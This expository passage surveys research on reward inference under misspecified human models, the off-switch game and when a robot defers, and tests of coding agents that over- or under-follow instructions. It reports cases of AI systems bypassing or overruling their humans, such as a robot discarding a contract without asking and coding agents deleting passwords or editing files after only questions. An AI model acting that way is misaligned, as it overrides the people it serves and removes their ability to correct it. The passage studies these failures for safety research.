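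The bound can be loose even where it holds. Suppose the human makes a Boltzmann choice between two options, and the unknown parameter is the difference in their value. If the candidates allow choices as lopsided as 90 to 10, then c is 0.09 and the multiplier 2 ÷ c is about 22. If they allow 99 to 1, the multiplier is about 200.

Hong and colleagues looked for this pattern in small navigation worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Their simulated players underestimated the chance of slipping, cared too much about early rewards, misjudged the engine's power or were still learning. In every case, smaller errors in the model of the player went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then trained a policy to imitate ten real players, who tended to crash before moving far enough sideways because they didn't allow for gravity. As the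 robot's model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards this policy, its estimate of the reward steadily improved. These results are encouraging, but each task had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the robot had little opportunity to mistake the effect of one feature for that of another.

Larger errors in the robot's model of the human seriously harm inference. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares a robot that knows a simulated person's bias with one that assumes a Boltzmann human. The wrong assumption hurt inference far more than changing the person's bias did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward, unaware of a better one further off. The robot that assumed a Boltzmann human inferred that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

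### Which errors a robot can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors are harmless given unlimited data, using two standards. Under the looser standard, the same behaviour must be best under both the inferred reward and the true reward. Under the stricter one, all other behaviours must also rank in the same order, which matters when the robot can't carry out the best plan and needs the next best.

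By the looser standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates any human who takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. That covers many kinds of noise, but not a systematic bias that makes a worse action the most common one, as with the short-sighted person above. By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error by either standard.

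Almost no model is robust to a wrong discount factor, the number that makes later reward count for less. Suppose a reward function gives 9 points for entering a café and subtracts 10 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is worth 9 points at the moment of entering, so the two cancel. A robot that assumes 0.9 can't tell from behaviour whether the reward function includes these points, and under that assumption it doesn't matter. With a discount factor of 0.5, the penalty is worth only 5 points, so every visit is worth 4. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor more or less arbitrarily. The models are just as sensitive to wrong beliefs about the effects of actions.

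*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that, for a very wide class of models, even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or in the effects of actions removes the guarantee of accurate inference. In 2022 Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct behaviour. Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion, partly because they assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, which excludes interchangeable rewards like the café payments. A robot with a short, well-chosen list of features may satisfy that assumption, but a short list is more likely to leave out something the true reward depends on.

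### Why behaviour alone cannot separate reward from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why a robot can't avoid these problems by learning the human model from behaviour too, without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, biases and mistakes included, and the robot observes only that behaviour.

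Every possible reward fits that behaviour if the planner is strange enough. When Maya leaves the dishes until morning, she may want quiet and act sensibly, want noise and reliably do the opposite of what would get it, or want nothing and follow a fixed routine. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the robot already knows what she would do in every situation, and all three explanations still fit. Whatever the robot does, its regret would be at least half the worst possible under some reward that fits her behaviour.

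When theories fit equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The noise-loving Maya is about as simple as the sensible one, since the program only needs a minus sign in front of the reward and another in front of the planner. The fixed routine is close to the simplest possible explanation, because its program needs little more than the behaviour itself.

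They also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the fixed routine, because human biases are intricate. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, because intricate biases make the behaviour itself intricate. Any program that reproduces the behaviour must therefore be long, and the accepted explanation could still be the shortest such program. But the problem of the two minus signs remains even if the conjecture is false.

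Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot needs some beliefs it can't get from observation, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and add that people must already share some of them, since people often agree about each other's motives.

Experiments can narrow the choice. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) notes that when a system only watches, a biased user can look exactly like an unbiased one in a rescaled environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that researchers may be able to identify rewards by changing people's environments and seeing how they respond. This method works only if people plan the same way before and after the change. It also can't rule out the noise-loving Maya, who would fail to get what she wants in a new kitchen too.

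Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether modest assumptions would let a robot learn both how a person plans and what they want. They assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the person is close to optimal or that the robot knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. Either additional assumption counts against the hypothesis that Maya loves noise. A neural network then learns how the person plans, and the robot uses this to infer the reward from the person's behaviour.

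The results on simulated people, including overconfident, short-sighted and easily tempted ones, were mixed. Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated a planner, and the loss from its inaccuracies outweighed the gain from learning, even when the robot knew some of the rewards. Shah and colleagues expected this loss to shrink as networks improved. In the meantime, they recommended a compromise in which the robot starts from biases that psychologists have already documented and uses data to learn the rest.

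## The off-switch game when the robot is overconfident

A robot that is wrong about what someone wants does less damage if that person can still stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study when a robot would let a human switch it off in the off-switch game, an assistance game with a single decision. The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch. Both players receive U if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it.

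Suppose Maya's household robot could throw out a stack of old papers. Its belief about U is a normal distribution with a mean of 1, so it expects her to be glad they are gone.

### Why an uncertain robot waits

The deference incentive, Δ, is what the robot expects to gain by waiting instead of taking the better of its other two options. If π(U) is the probability that Maya allows an action worth U,

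Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average over the robot's own belief.

If Maya is perfectly rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. If the robot didn't wait for her, it would act, because it expects the action to be worth 1 point. Waiting and acting give the same result when U is positive, but waiting avoids the loss when U is negative. Δ is therefore the probability that U is negative multiplied by the average loss in those cases. If the mean of U were negative, a robot that didn't wait would switch itself off, and Δ would be the probability that U is positive multiplied by the average gain in those cases.

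Neither product can be negative, so with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. This is the first theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who compare it to the standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers a person's expected reward. The robot learns from Maya's decision whether U is positive or negative. It would learn nothing about U from a power cut, and if its off switch worked at random, it would have no reason to leave the switch alone.

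The theorem does not require the robot's belief to be accurate. A robot that is almost sure Maya wants the papers gone, and is wrong, will still wait and let her stop it. But its incentive to wait may be tiny. For a normal belief with a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ,

Δ = σ × φ(μ ÷ σ) − μ × Φ(−μ ÷ σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, Δ is about 0.083. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it is about 0.000002.

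If interrupting Maya carries a penalty of 0.01 points, the first robot still asks, but the second throws out the papers without asking. With this penalty, a robot whose estimate has a mean of 1 asks only if the standard deviation is above about 0.58.

Suppose the stack contains the only copy of a contract, and the true value of throwing it out is −5. The first robot asks, Maya stops it, and they lose 0.01 points. The second robot throws the stack out without asking, and they lose 5 points. The first robot gave values of −5 or below a total probability of only about one in a billion. It asked because it saw a 16% chance of a loss of any size, while the second robot put that chance at about one in 32,000. So a robot can be badly wrong about the size of a possible harm and still ask, as long as it has enough doubt about whether the action is good.

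### A robot that is certain

A robot with no uncertainty about U expects to gain nothing by letting Maya decide. If she is perfectly rational and waiting for her has no downside, the robot is indifferent between waiting and doing what it already thinks is best. If it thinks she might choose wrongly, it prefers not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state as a corollary that when the robot is certain about U, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational.

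If asking carries any penalty, the robot is no longer indifferent. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove that a robot that is certain of its belief then never defers, even to a rational human. They point out that their results for messages without a penalty depend only on whether the robot's belief is a single value, not on whether that value is correct.

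They also simulated 1,000 people with different tastes. Each robot learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy comparisons, then decided whether to introduce something new, leave things as they were or ask. A robot that kept only its best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never asked. Three robots that tracked their uncertainty, using approximations of differing accuracy, made similar decisions to one another. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a rough estimate of uncertainty is much better than none.

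### A human who makes mistakes

There are times when a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. To study less extreme cases, they assume a noisily rational human. With β as a multiplier, as elsewhere here, the probability that Maya allows the action is

π(U) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−βU)).

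If the robot's belief is normal, their second theorem gives

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

A correction is a decision by Maya that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her corrections being related to U. It grows with the robot's variance, σ², and contains π′(U), the rate at which Maya becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if her corrections were unrelated to U, like power cuts.

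The two terms balance exactly when β = 2|μ| ÷ σ². Suppose Maya refuses, and compare any positive value u with −u. Under the robot's belief, u is exp(2μu ÷ σ²) times as likely as −u, but her refusal is exp(βu) times as likely if the value is −u as if it is u. When β is above the threshold, the refusal outweighs the robot's belief for every u, so the robot does better by letting her decide, whereas below the threshold it would still want to act after she refused.

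For the robot with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 2. At that level of rationality, Maya would stop an action worth −1 about 88% of the time. For the robot with a standard deviation of 0.25, the threshold is 32. The threshold is inversely proportional to the variance, so a robot whose standard deviation is four times too small will defer only to a human who is 16 times more rational.

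*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumptions of a normal belief and a Boltzmann human. In its more general model, a robot that would otherwise act should wait if the expected harm the human would rightly stop exceeds the expected good she would wrongly stop. Suppose Maya chooses wrongly at the same rate whatever is at stake, and asking her has no downside apart from her mistakes. The first robot will then wait as long as it thinks she errs less than about 7% of the time, while the second will wait only if it thinks she errs less than once in 560,000 decisions.

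### Underrating the human

A robot with a reasonable belief about U can also bypass Maya because it underrates her. Suppose its standard deviation is 1 and her β is 5, well above the threshold of 2. If the robot knows her β, Δ is 0.068 and it waits. If it assumes a β of 1, it calculates Δ as −0.125 and acts. In the table, asking again deducts 0.01 points, and Δ excludes this deduction.

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | What it assumes about Maya | Δ | What it does | Reward if U is really −5 |
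|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfectly rational | 0.083 | Waits | −0.01 |
| 0.25 | Perfectly rational | 0.000002 | Acts | −5 |
| 1 | β = 5 | 0.068 | Waits | −0.01 |
| 1 | β = 1 | −0.125 | Acts | −5 |

Even the robot in the last row believes that Maya would, more than 99% of the time, stop an action worth −5. It doesn't ask, because it considers such a bad outcome almost impossible and expects her to make many mistakes about actions that gain or lose about a point.

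The robot in the second row needs a wider belief about what Maya wants, while the one in the last row needs a better model of how she decides. A wider belief would also fix the last robot, but only if the belief's standard deviation rose above about 1.41.

If the robot overestimates how rational Maya is, it is more willing to wait for her decision, which keeps the off switch working. But Freedman and Gleave (2022) note in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that if the human mistakenly approves a plan with subtly harmful consequences, a robot that thinks she is rational will draw false conclusions about what she wants and act on them later.

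### The cost of too much uncertainty

If overconfidence is dangerous, a designer might make the robot much less certain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea by simulating a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows how the action's value varies across customers, and the robot receives a noisy signal of what its customer wants. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by having it treat the signal as noisier than it is.

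The robot produced the most value when the standard deviation of its belief matched that of the correct posterior. Uncertainty beyond that point strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced its value to the customer. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. A robot that underuses the customer's signal is more likely to propose the wrong action, and the customer can only accept or reject the proposal.

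When the robot is considering only one action, too wide a prior can do little harm. Suppose the correct belief about Maya's papers has a standard deviation of 0.25 and her β is 5. A robot that uses a standard deviation of 1 will ask her in cases where it should simply act. Her occasional mistakes then lose about 0.01 points per decision on average, on top of the burden of asking. That loss is worth accepting if the designer isn't sure that 0.25 is right. The harm grows if the robot makes thousands of small decisions a day or has to choose among many plans. Freedman and Gleave describe a robot that asks whether to shut off before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. It would be safe, but so annoying that it would be practically useless.

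### What the guarantee needs

The first theorem assumes that the human is rational and knows everything relevant, that asking the human carries no penalty, and that the game lasts one round. It also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide. They left the effects of a misspecified model to future work. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the result weakens if the robot is overconfident or the human is irrational.

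Repeating the game can remove the robot's incentive to switch off, even when the human is rational. In an example by Freedman and Gleave, a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. It proposes the action worth −1, and the human tells it to switch off. The robot correctly infers that this action is bad, but it stays on because it may still find a better one. Letting the human reply "wait" as well as "switch off" solves the problem, because she can then reject one proposal without ending the game. If she still tells the robot to switch off, it has no reason to refuse.

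*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) traces the comparison with free information to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem, which assumes an agent that maximises expected reward and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. A robot built to give extra weight to the worst case might prefer not to learn, because the evidence could mislead it. A robot that recognises that its own updating might go wrong can also have reason to refuse free information. Neth expects real systems to be in this position, because exact updating is often too hard to compute.

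Even a robot that values information may not defer. In Neth's example, a robot is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly rational Alice first is worth 40.5. But if she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, because she misspeaks or is deceiving herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. If ε is above about 1.2%, the robot does better to book without asking.

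Rob would still not object to hearing Alice's answer if it could then do as it liked. With ε at 2%, it would book the hotel whether she said yes or no. A robot that is willing to listen may still refuse to defer, because deferring means agreeing in advance to follow her answer.

This is a problem for the original purpose of the off-switch game. Designers find it hard to specify the right reward, and their mistakes would be less serious if the robot always deferred. But once human signals can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its prior, which Neth argues is presumably just as hard to specify. One objection is that a robot should sometimes overrule people who make mistakes, as with the toddler. Neth accepts that this can look sensible if the robot's prior is reasonable, but a robot with a strange prior would use the same reasoning to ignore people who were right. Neth borrows an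 example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange. A robot confident enough in such a plan might carry it out without asking.

### When a robot with the right prior bypasses the human

A robot that doesn't defer may still have an accurate prior. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a human and a robot who each know something the other doesn't. In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has code that works on only one version, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and both players know this. The table shows the reward for running the code; not running it gives 0.

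| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the wrong code would crash her computer, and to agree on version 2.0. The average reward is then (−1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1. If the robot instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1.75, the best the pair can achieve without talking. The robot therefore bypasses her half the time, even though its prior is correct, she is rational and asking doesn't reduce the reward.

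The first theorem doesn't apply because the person no longer knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the robot's private information adds nothing to what the person knows. Always deferring is also optimal if the robot can tell her everything it has observed. If the robot could tell her which code it had, she would run the code only on the matching system, and the average reward would rise to 2.

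Giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. In a variant with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, one type of code is worth 1, −2 and 3 on them, and the other is worth −5, 3 and 3. If the human knows only whether her version starts with 1 or 2, the robot should always ask. If she knows the exact version, the robot should ask only about the second type of code. She can then infer the type from being asked, and refuse only on version 1.0. The average reward rises from 1 to 4/3. The same pattern appears if she doesn't take the robot's decision to ask as a clue.

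Private information can also stop a robot from asking when the human ought to intervene. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that has detected a broken shelf bracket. Fetching an item at high speed will probably bring the stack down, with an average loss of 840 points. The supervisor can't see the bracket. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard and a 70% chance of a safe retrieval worth 430 points, so she expects to gain 49 points and would approve. Asking carries a 100-point penalty and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot goes ahead.

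If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would take the question as a warning and stop the retrieval. Tong shows that the supervisor can learn this over repeated rounds. The failure depends partly on the game's rules, which allow the robot only to go ahead or ask. A robot that could withdraw its own proposal wouldn't need her to stop it.

These examples show that misspecification is hard to detect from a robot's behavior alone. The robot that ran the older code without asking did not have an overconfident prior, though an observer might reasonably suspect one. To tell the cases apart, a designer would need to know what the robot had observed and what probability it assigned to each outcome.

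Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the human can be worrying even when it maximises the shared reward, because that reward may leave out some of what she cares about. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) therefore tries to make the robot defer in an adapted version of their game by ranking its objectives, so that its willingness to be switched off does not depend only on its uncertainty about what the human wants.

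## Obeying orders or inferring preferences: a simulated test

In the off-switch game, the robot starts with a belief about what the human wants. Milli and colleagues study a robot that has to form this belief from the human's orders while deciding whether to follow them.

In each round of Milli and colleagues' supervision game, the human orders the robot to take one of several actions. The robot sees the order, then chooses any action, and both players receive that action's reward. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, with θ as the weights. The human knows θ but sometimes gives the wrong order. In the version they analyse, one round has no effect on the next, so the robot has nothing to gain from experimenting.

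They measure two things. Obedience is the probability that the robot does what the human ordered. The autonomy advantage, A, is the extra reward it earns on average by making its own choice:

A = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action].

A robot that follows every order has an obedience of 1 and an A of zero, so a robot has to disobey sometimes to have a positive A.

### What the robot gains when its model is right

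A robot that maximises expected reward never does worse on average than one that obeys, provided its prior and its model of the human are correct. It can always follow the latest order, and it does something else only when it expects more reward, though individual choices can still turn out badly.

Suppose Maya's household robot now takes orders about the dishes. As before, she wants either a clean kitchen or a quiet evening, the robot's prior is 0.7 for clean, and her β is 1. She orders the best option 67% of the time, washing by hand 24% and the worst option 9%, so an obedient robot earns an average of 1.58 points an evening. An inferring robot obeys if her first order is to run the dishwasher or leave the dishes. An order to wash by hand still gives it no information about which she wants, so it runs the dishwasher instead. It obeys 76% of first orders, and its A is 0.10.

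After many evenings, the robot is almost sure what Maya wants and does it regardless of her orders. It then earns 2 points an evening, so A rises to 0.42. Its obedience falls to 67%, the share of evenings when her order is the best one. Milli and colleagues prove that the same happens with any estimation method that converges on the true θ.

The robot has more to gain from disobeying a less rational person. If Maya's β were 0.5, A would eventually reach 0.68. But a less rational person's orders are also weaker evidence of what they want, and in the simulations A took longer to rise. If Maya were perfectly rational, the best robot would obey every order.

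### A wrong rationality coefficient

Milli and colleagues compare two ways to estimate θ. The Bayes-optimal robot uses the posterior mean, the average of θ over its belief. The maximum-likelihood robot ignores the prior and picks the θ that makes the orders so far most probable. Milli and colleagues find that a wrong β never changes the maximum-likelihood robot's actions, though it can change the Bayes-optimal robot's.

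With β as a multiplier, the probability of an order is proportional to exp(β × θ·φ), where φ lists the ordered action's features and θ·φ is their sum weighted by θ. β and θ enter only through their product. Suppose Maya's orders fit best when β × θ is (2, −1). A robot that assumes a β of 1 estimates θ as (2, −1), and one that assumes 0.5 estimates it as (4, −2). The second robot assigns every action twice the value but ranks the actions the same way, so both robots act alike. In general, a robot that assumes β′ when the true coefficient is β scales its estimate of θ by β ÷ β′, which is positive and so can't change which action ranks highest.

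The Bayes-optimal robot can't rescale θ so freely, because its prior makes some sizes of θ more likely than others. The assumed β then determines how much weight an order gets relative to the prior. Maya's order to leave the dishes multiplies the odds of "quiet" over "clean" by exp(2β). With a β of 1, the robot's belief in "quiet" rises to 0.76, as before, and it obeys. With a β of 0.2, the belief rises only to 0.39, and the robot runs the dishwasher. A maximum-likelihood robot would obey in both cases, because her order is more probable under "quiet" whenever β is above zero.

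The result depends on the same β applying to every order. If Maya thinks carefully about the dishes but gives careless orders about the laundry, no single rescaling corrects the estimate, and the robot will give the laundry orders too much weight.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) used simulated grid worlds to measure how assuming the wrong rationality level, β, affects robots that do use a prior. Their robot learned from five demonstrations, comparisons or presses of a stop button. Assuming a β of 1 led to much higher regret when the simulated person was noisier than assumed, but did little harm when the person was more rational. A robot that first estimated β from tasks with known rewards did about as well as one given the true value. Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't estimate β to guess low.

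That advice is sound for learning, but a robot that underestimates people's rationality is more likely to overrule them, as in the off-switch game. Ghosal and colleagues argue that underestimating a perfectly rational person is harmless, but they assume a uniform prior. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to the robot that overruled Maya, which started out favouring "clean".

The maximum-likelihood robot is more likely to obey at the start. After one order, it can always make that order more probable by scaling up the weights that favour it, so Milli and colleagues cap the size of θ at some large number. They prove that the robot then follows any first order that is best under some θ. It follows the first order whenever any other inferring robot would, while a Bayes-optimal robot with an unusual prior might refuse.

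### An order that no candidate explains

Even the maximum-likelihood robot disobeys the first order if no θ makes that order the best choice. The kitchen example includes such an order. Each option has two features, cleanliness and quiet. Running the dishwasher scores (2, 0), washing by hand (1, 1) and leaving the dishes (0, 2). The table shows each option's value under several pairs of weights.

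| Weight on cleanliness | Weight on quiet | Run the dishwasher | Wash by hand | Leave until morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The value of washing by hand is always exactly halfway between the values of the other two options, so it can tie for best but never beat both, whatever the weights. Milli and colleagues' example has the same structure, with three actions whose features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1).

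Maya may have a good reason for the order. Suppose she wants the dishes clean but also wants her grandmother's china kept out of the machine, and keeping it out is worth 2 points to her. Running the dishwasher is then worth 2 points, washing by hand 3 and leaving the dishes 2. With a β of 1, she orders hand washing 58% of the time. A robot with only "clean" and "quiet" among its candidates never washes by hand, so it earns 2 points every evening, while an obedient robot would average 2.58.

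| What Maya wants | Stage | Obedience | Autonomy advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean or quiet, both on the robot's list | First order | 76% | 0.10 |
| Clean or quiet, both on the robot's list | After many evenings | 67% | 0.42 |
| Clean dishes and safe china | First order | 42% | −0.58 |
| Clean dishes and safe china | After many evenings | About 21% | −0.58 |

Obedience falls in both cases as the robot becomes more confident, so you can't tell from a fall in obedience whether the robot has learned what Maya wants. More orders don't help the robot that lacks the china feature. It treats the orders to wash by hand as mistakes, and its belief drifts between two candidates that are both wrong. The autonomy advantage has become a loss compared with obeying, which Milli and colleagues call "the rebellion regret".

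### Missing and extra features

Milli and colleagues tested larger versions of this problem in simulation. They used normal distributions to draw the human's ten weights at the start of each run and new features for each of ten actions in every round. The human was noisily rational, with a β of 0.5 (2 in their notation), and the robot used maximum likelihood. To misspecify the model, they changed how many features the robot could see.

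When its model was missing features, the robot obeyed less than it would have with the correct model, and A could turn negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a robot that simply followed her orders. The robot mistakes the missing features' influence on her orders for noise, so it overrules orders that were right.

With irrelevant features added, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model. Its A was still positive and eventually reached the full value. The robot can still represent the true reward by giving each irrelevant feature a weight of zero, and it learns to do so after enough orders. Until then, the extra features give it more ways to explain an order. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

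The same thing can happen in the kitchen. Suppose the robot has no feature for china but has one for using the sink, which Maya doesn't care about. Some candidates now make washing by hand the best option, so the robot can learn to do it, but for the wrong reason. It may then wash plastic boxes by hand too.

That kind of error can't arise in the simulations, because Milli and colleagues drew every feature independently, so an irrelevant feature never matched a relevant one for long. Features in real data often aren't independent, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained neural networks to infer rewards from more than 50,000 simulated comparisons in each of three robot tasks. The learned rewards predicted new comparisons with 93% to 98% accuracy, but robots that maximised them often failed.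 The table compares these robots with ones trained on the true reward.

| Task | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding robot's training examples, the spoon approached almost entirely from the front. The robot learned to keep moving the spoon in that direction, so it tended to move toward the space behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Its inputs included the angles and speeds of its joints, which did not directly affect the true reward. The more of these inputs Tien and colleagues removed, the better the robot performed.

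Milli and colleagues' advice seems right when the robot sees its features in many combinations, but it seems risky when an irrelevant feature usually accompanies what the person wants. A missing feature is still worse in one respect, because varied data cannot make up for it.

### Obeying the first ten orders

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect missing features, based on the fact that a maximum-likelihood robot follows any first order that some candidate can explain.

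1. The robot obeys the first ten orders, whatever it thinks of them.
2. For each of these orders, it estimates θ from that order alone, as if it were the first, and works out which action would be best under the estimate.
3. It counts how often this action is the one the human ordered.
4. If the share is close to one, the robot starts acting on an estimate from all the orders so far. If not, it concludes that its features are probably wrong and goes on obeying.

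In the simulations, a robot with this check earned a higher A than one without it when features were missing, and an equal A when none were missing. Bobu and colleagues' robot arm, described earlier, checks for a similar problem by measuring how much effort a person's push wastes. The ten-order check doesn't need to measure effort, but it can only detect whether any candidate explains the orders.

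The robot gives up A while it obeys for ten rounds, but this loss is small because it has little to gain before it has learned much. It can lose more from a false alarm, because it then obeys permanently. Even when a feature is missing, permanent obedience is a mistake if the feature matters little and the robot could still have improved on the human's orders.

False alarms are common if people often give orders that no candidate explains. When Maya wants only a clean kitchen or a quiet evening, she still orders hand washing by mistake on 24% of evenings. The chance that she never does so in ten orders is 6%, so a robot that insisted on full agreement would nearly always reject a correct model. If the robot instead rejected the model only after four or more such orders, it would still reject a correct model 21% of the time, and it would miss the china 7% of the time. To choose a good threshold,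 the designer needs to know how often Maya makes this mistake. Milli and colleagues expect agreement close to one only if orders that no candidate explains are rare.

The check also stops working when the robot has many features. Each action can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its features. An action can be the single best choice under some weights only if its point is a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Of ten points on a line, only the two at the ends are corners. If the features follow a normal distribution, as in the simulations, ten points have 5.5 corners on average in two dimensions and 8.2 in three. In nine or more dimensions, all ten are corners, apart from rare coincidences.

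If a person cares only about things the robot can't measure, her orders are random with respect to its features. A robot with one feature would explain 20% of her orders, one with two features 55%, and one with three 82%. A robot with nine would explain every order, pass the check and begin to overrule her, although it had learned nothing about what she wants. This makes the two pieces of advice hard to combine, since each feature a designer adds for safety makes the check less likely to detect that another is missing. The check can also miss a programming error in the reward, as the next section shows.

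### Following the instruction or the intent

Coding agents, language models that edit files and run programs on a user's computer, also have to decide whether to do exactly what someone typed or what the person probably meant. Recent tests have found that they sometimes follow instructions too literally and sometimes depart from them when they shouldn't.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, studied instructions that leave something out. In their main example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The project's records show that timed-out payments have usually gone through, so an agent that does only what the user asked will charge customers twice. The test has 64 tasks in software and research. Each task has five requirements, all of which the agent can discover from the project, but the user's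 first instruction covers at most two.

With eight leading models, agents that treated the instruction as evidence met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on their first attempt than agents that treated it as complete. They still met all five requirements much less often than agents that received the full list. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, completed 64% of tasks with the full list, 11% when it had to infer the remaining requirements, and 3% when it followed the instruction literally. In 25 of 100 failed attempts that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent had replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own.

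These results favour inference, but every task in the test requires more than the user asked for, so an agent can't lose points for doing something the user didn't want.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for that error in *Overeager Coding Agents*. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and an old file with the only copy of a set of passwords. Three of the four agents they tried deleted the passwords. In the paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of them when the researchers removed only that passage.

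How often an agent overstepped depended more on the software around the model than on the model itself. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model inside it. The other three products overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%. The measure doesn't account for whether the agent finished the job or how often it interrupted the user, so it reflects the benefit of asking but not the burden on the user.

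An agent may also treat a question as an order. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, continued 100 real coding sessions with a simulated user who asked only "how" and "why" questions. Depending on the model, the agent edited files in 6 to 31 of the sessions. In one, Kimi K3 reasoned that a question about better ways to build some software might be an invitation to make the change, and made it. Some of the edits were trivial; a person who checked ten of the sessions found three edits that had counted against an agent but changed only comments or documents.

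OpenAI's written rules for its models try to avoid both errors. As *SpecEval* (2025) quotes them, an assistant should consider the intent and context behind an instruction, but should never pursue goals that the instruction doesn't state or imply. This rule would forbid deleting the passwords. It is less clear in the payment example, where the user never mentioned double charges but would certainly object to them.

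How far to trust an inference also depends on who gives the instructions. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn this in a game about stacking coloured blocks. Two speakers, Pia and Lisa, sometimes leave out a colour or a number. The obvious guess is that the new stack matches the last one, which is always right for Pia but wrong in 8 of 12 cases for Lisa. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5 but always gets a true answer. Guessing is therefore worth 10 points with Pia and −3.3 on average with Lisa, while asking is worth 5 with either. A player who knew both speakers would ask Lisa about all 12 of her incomplete instructions and never ask Pia.

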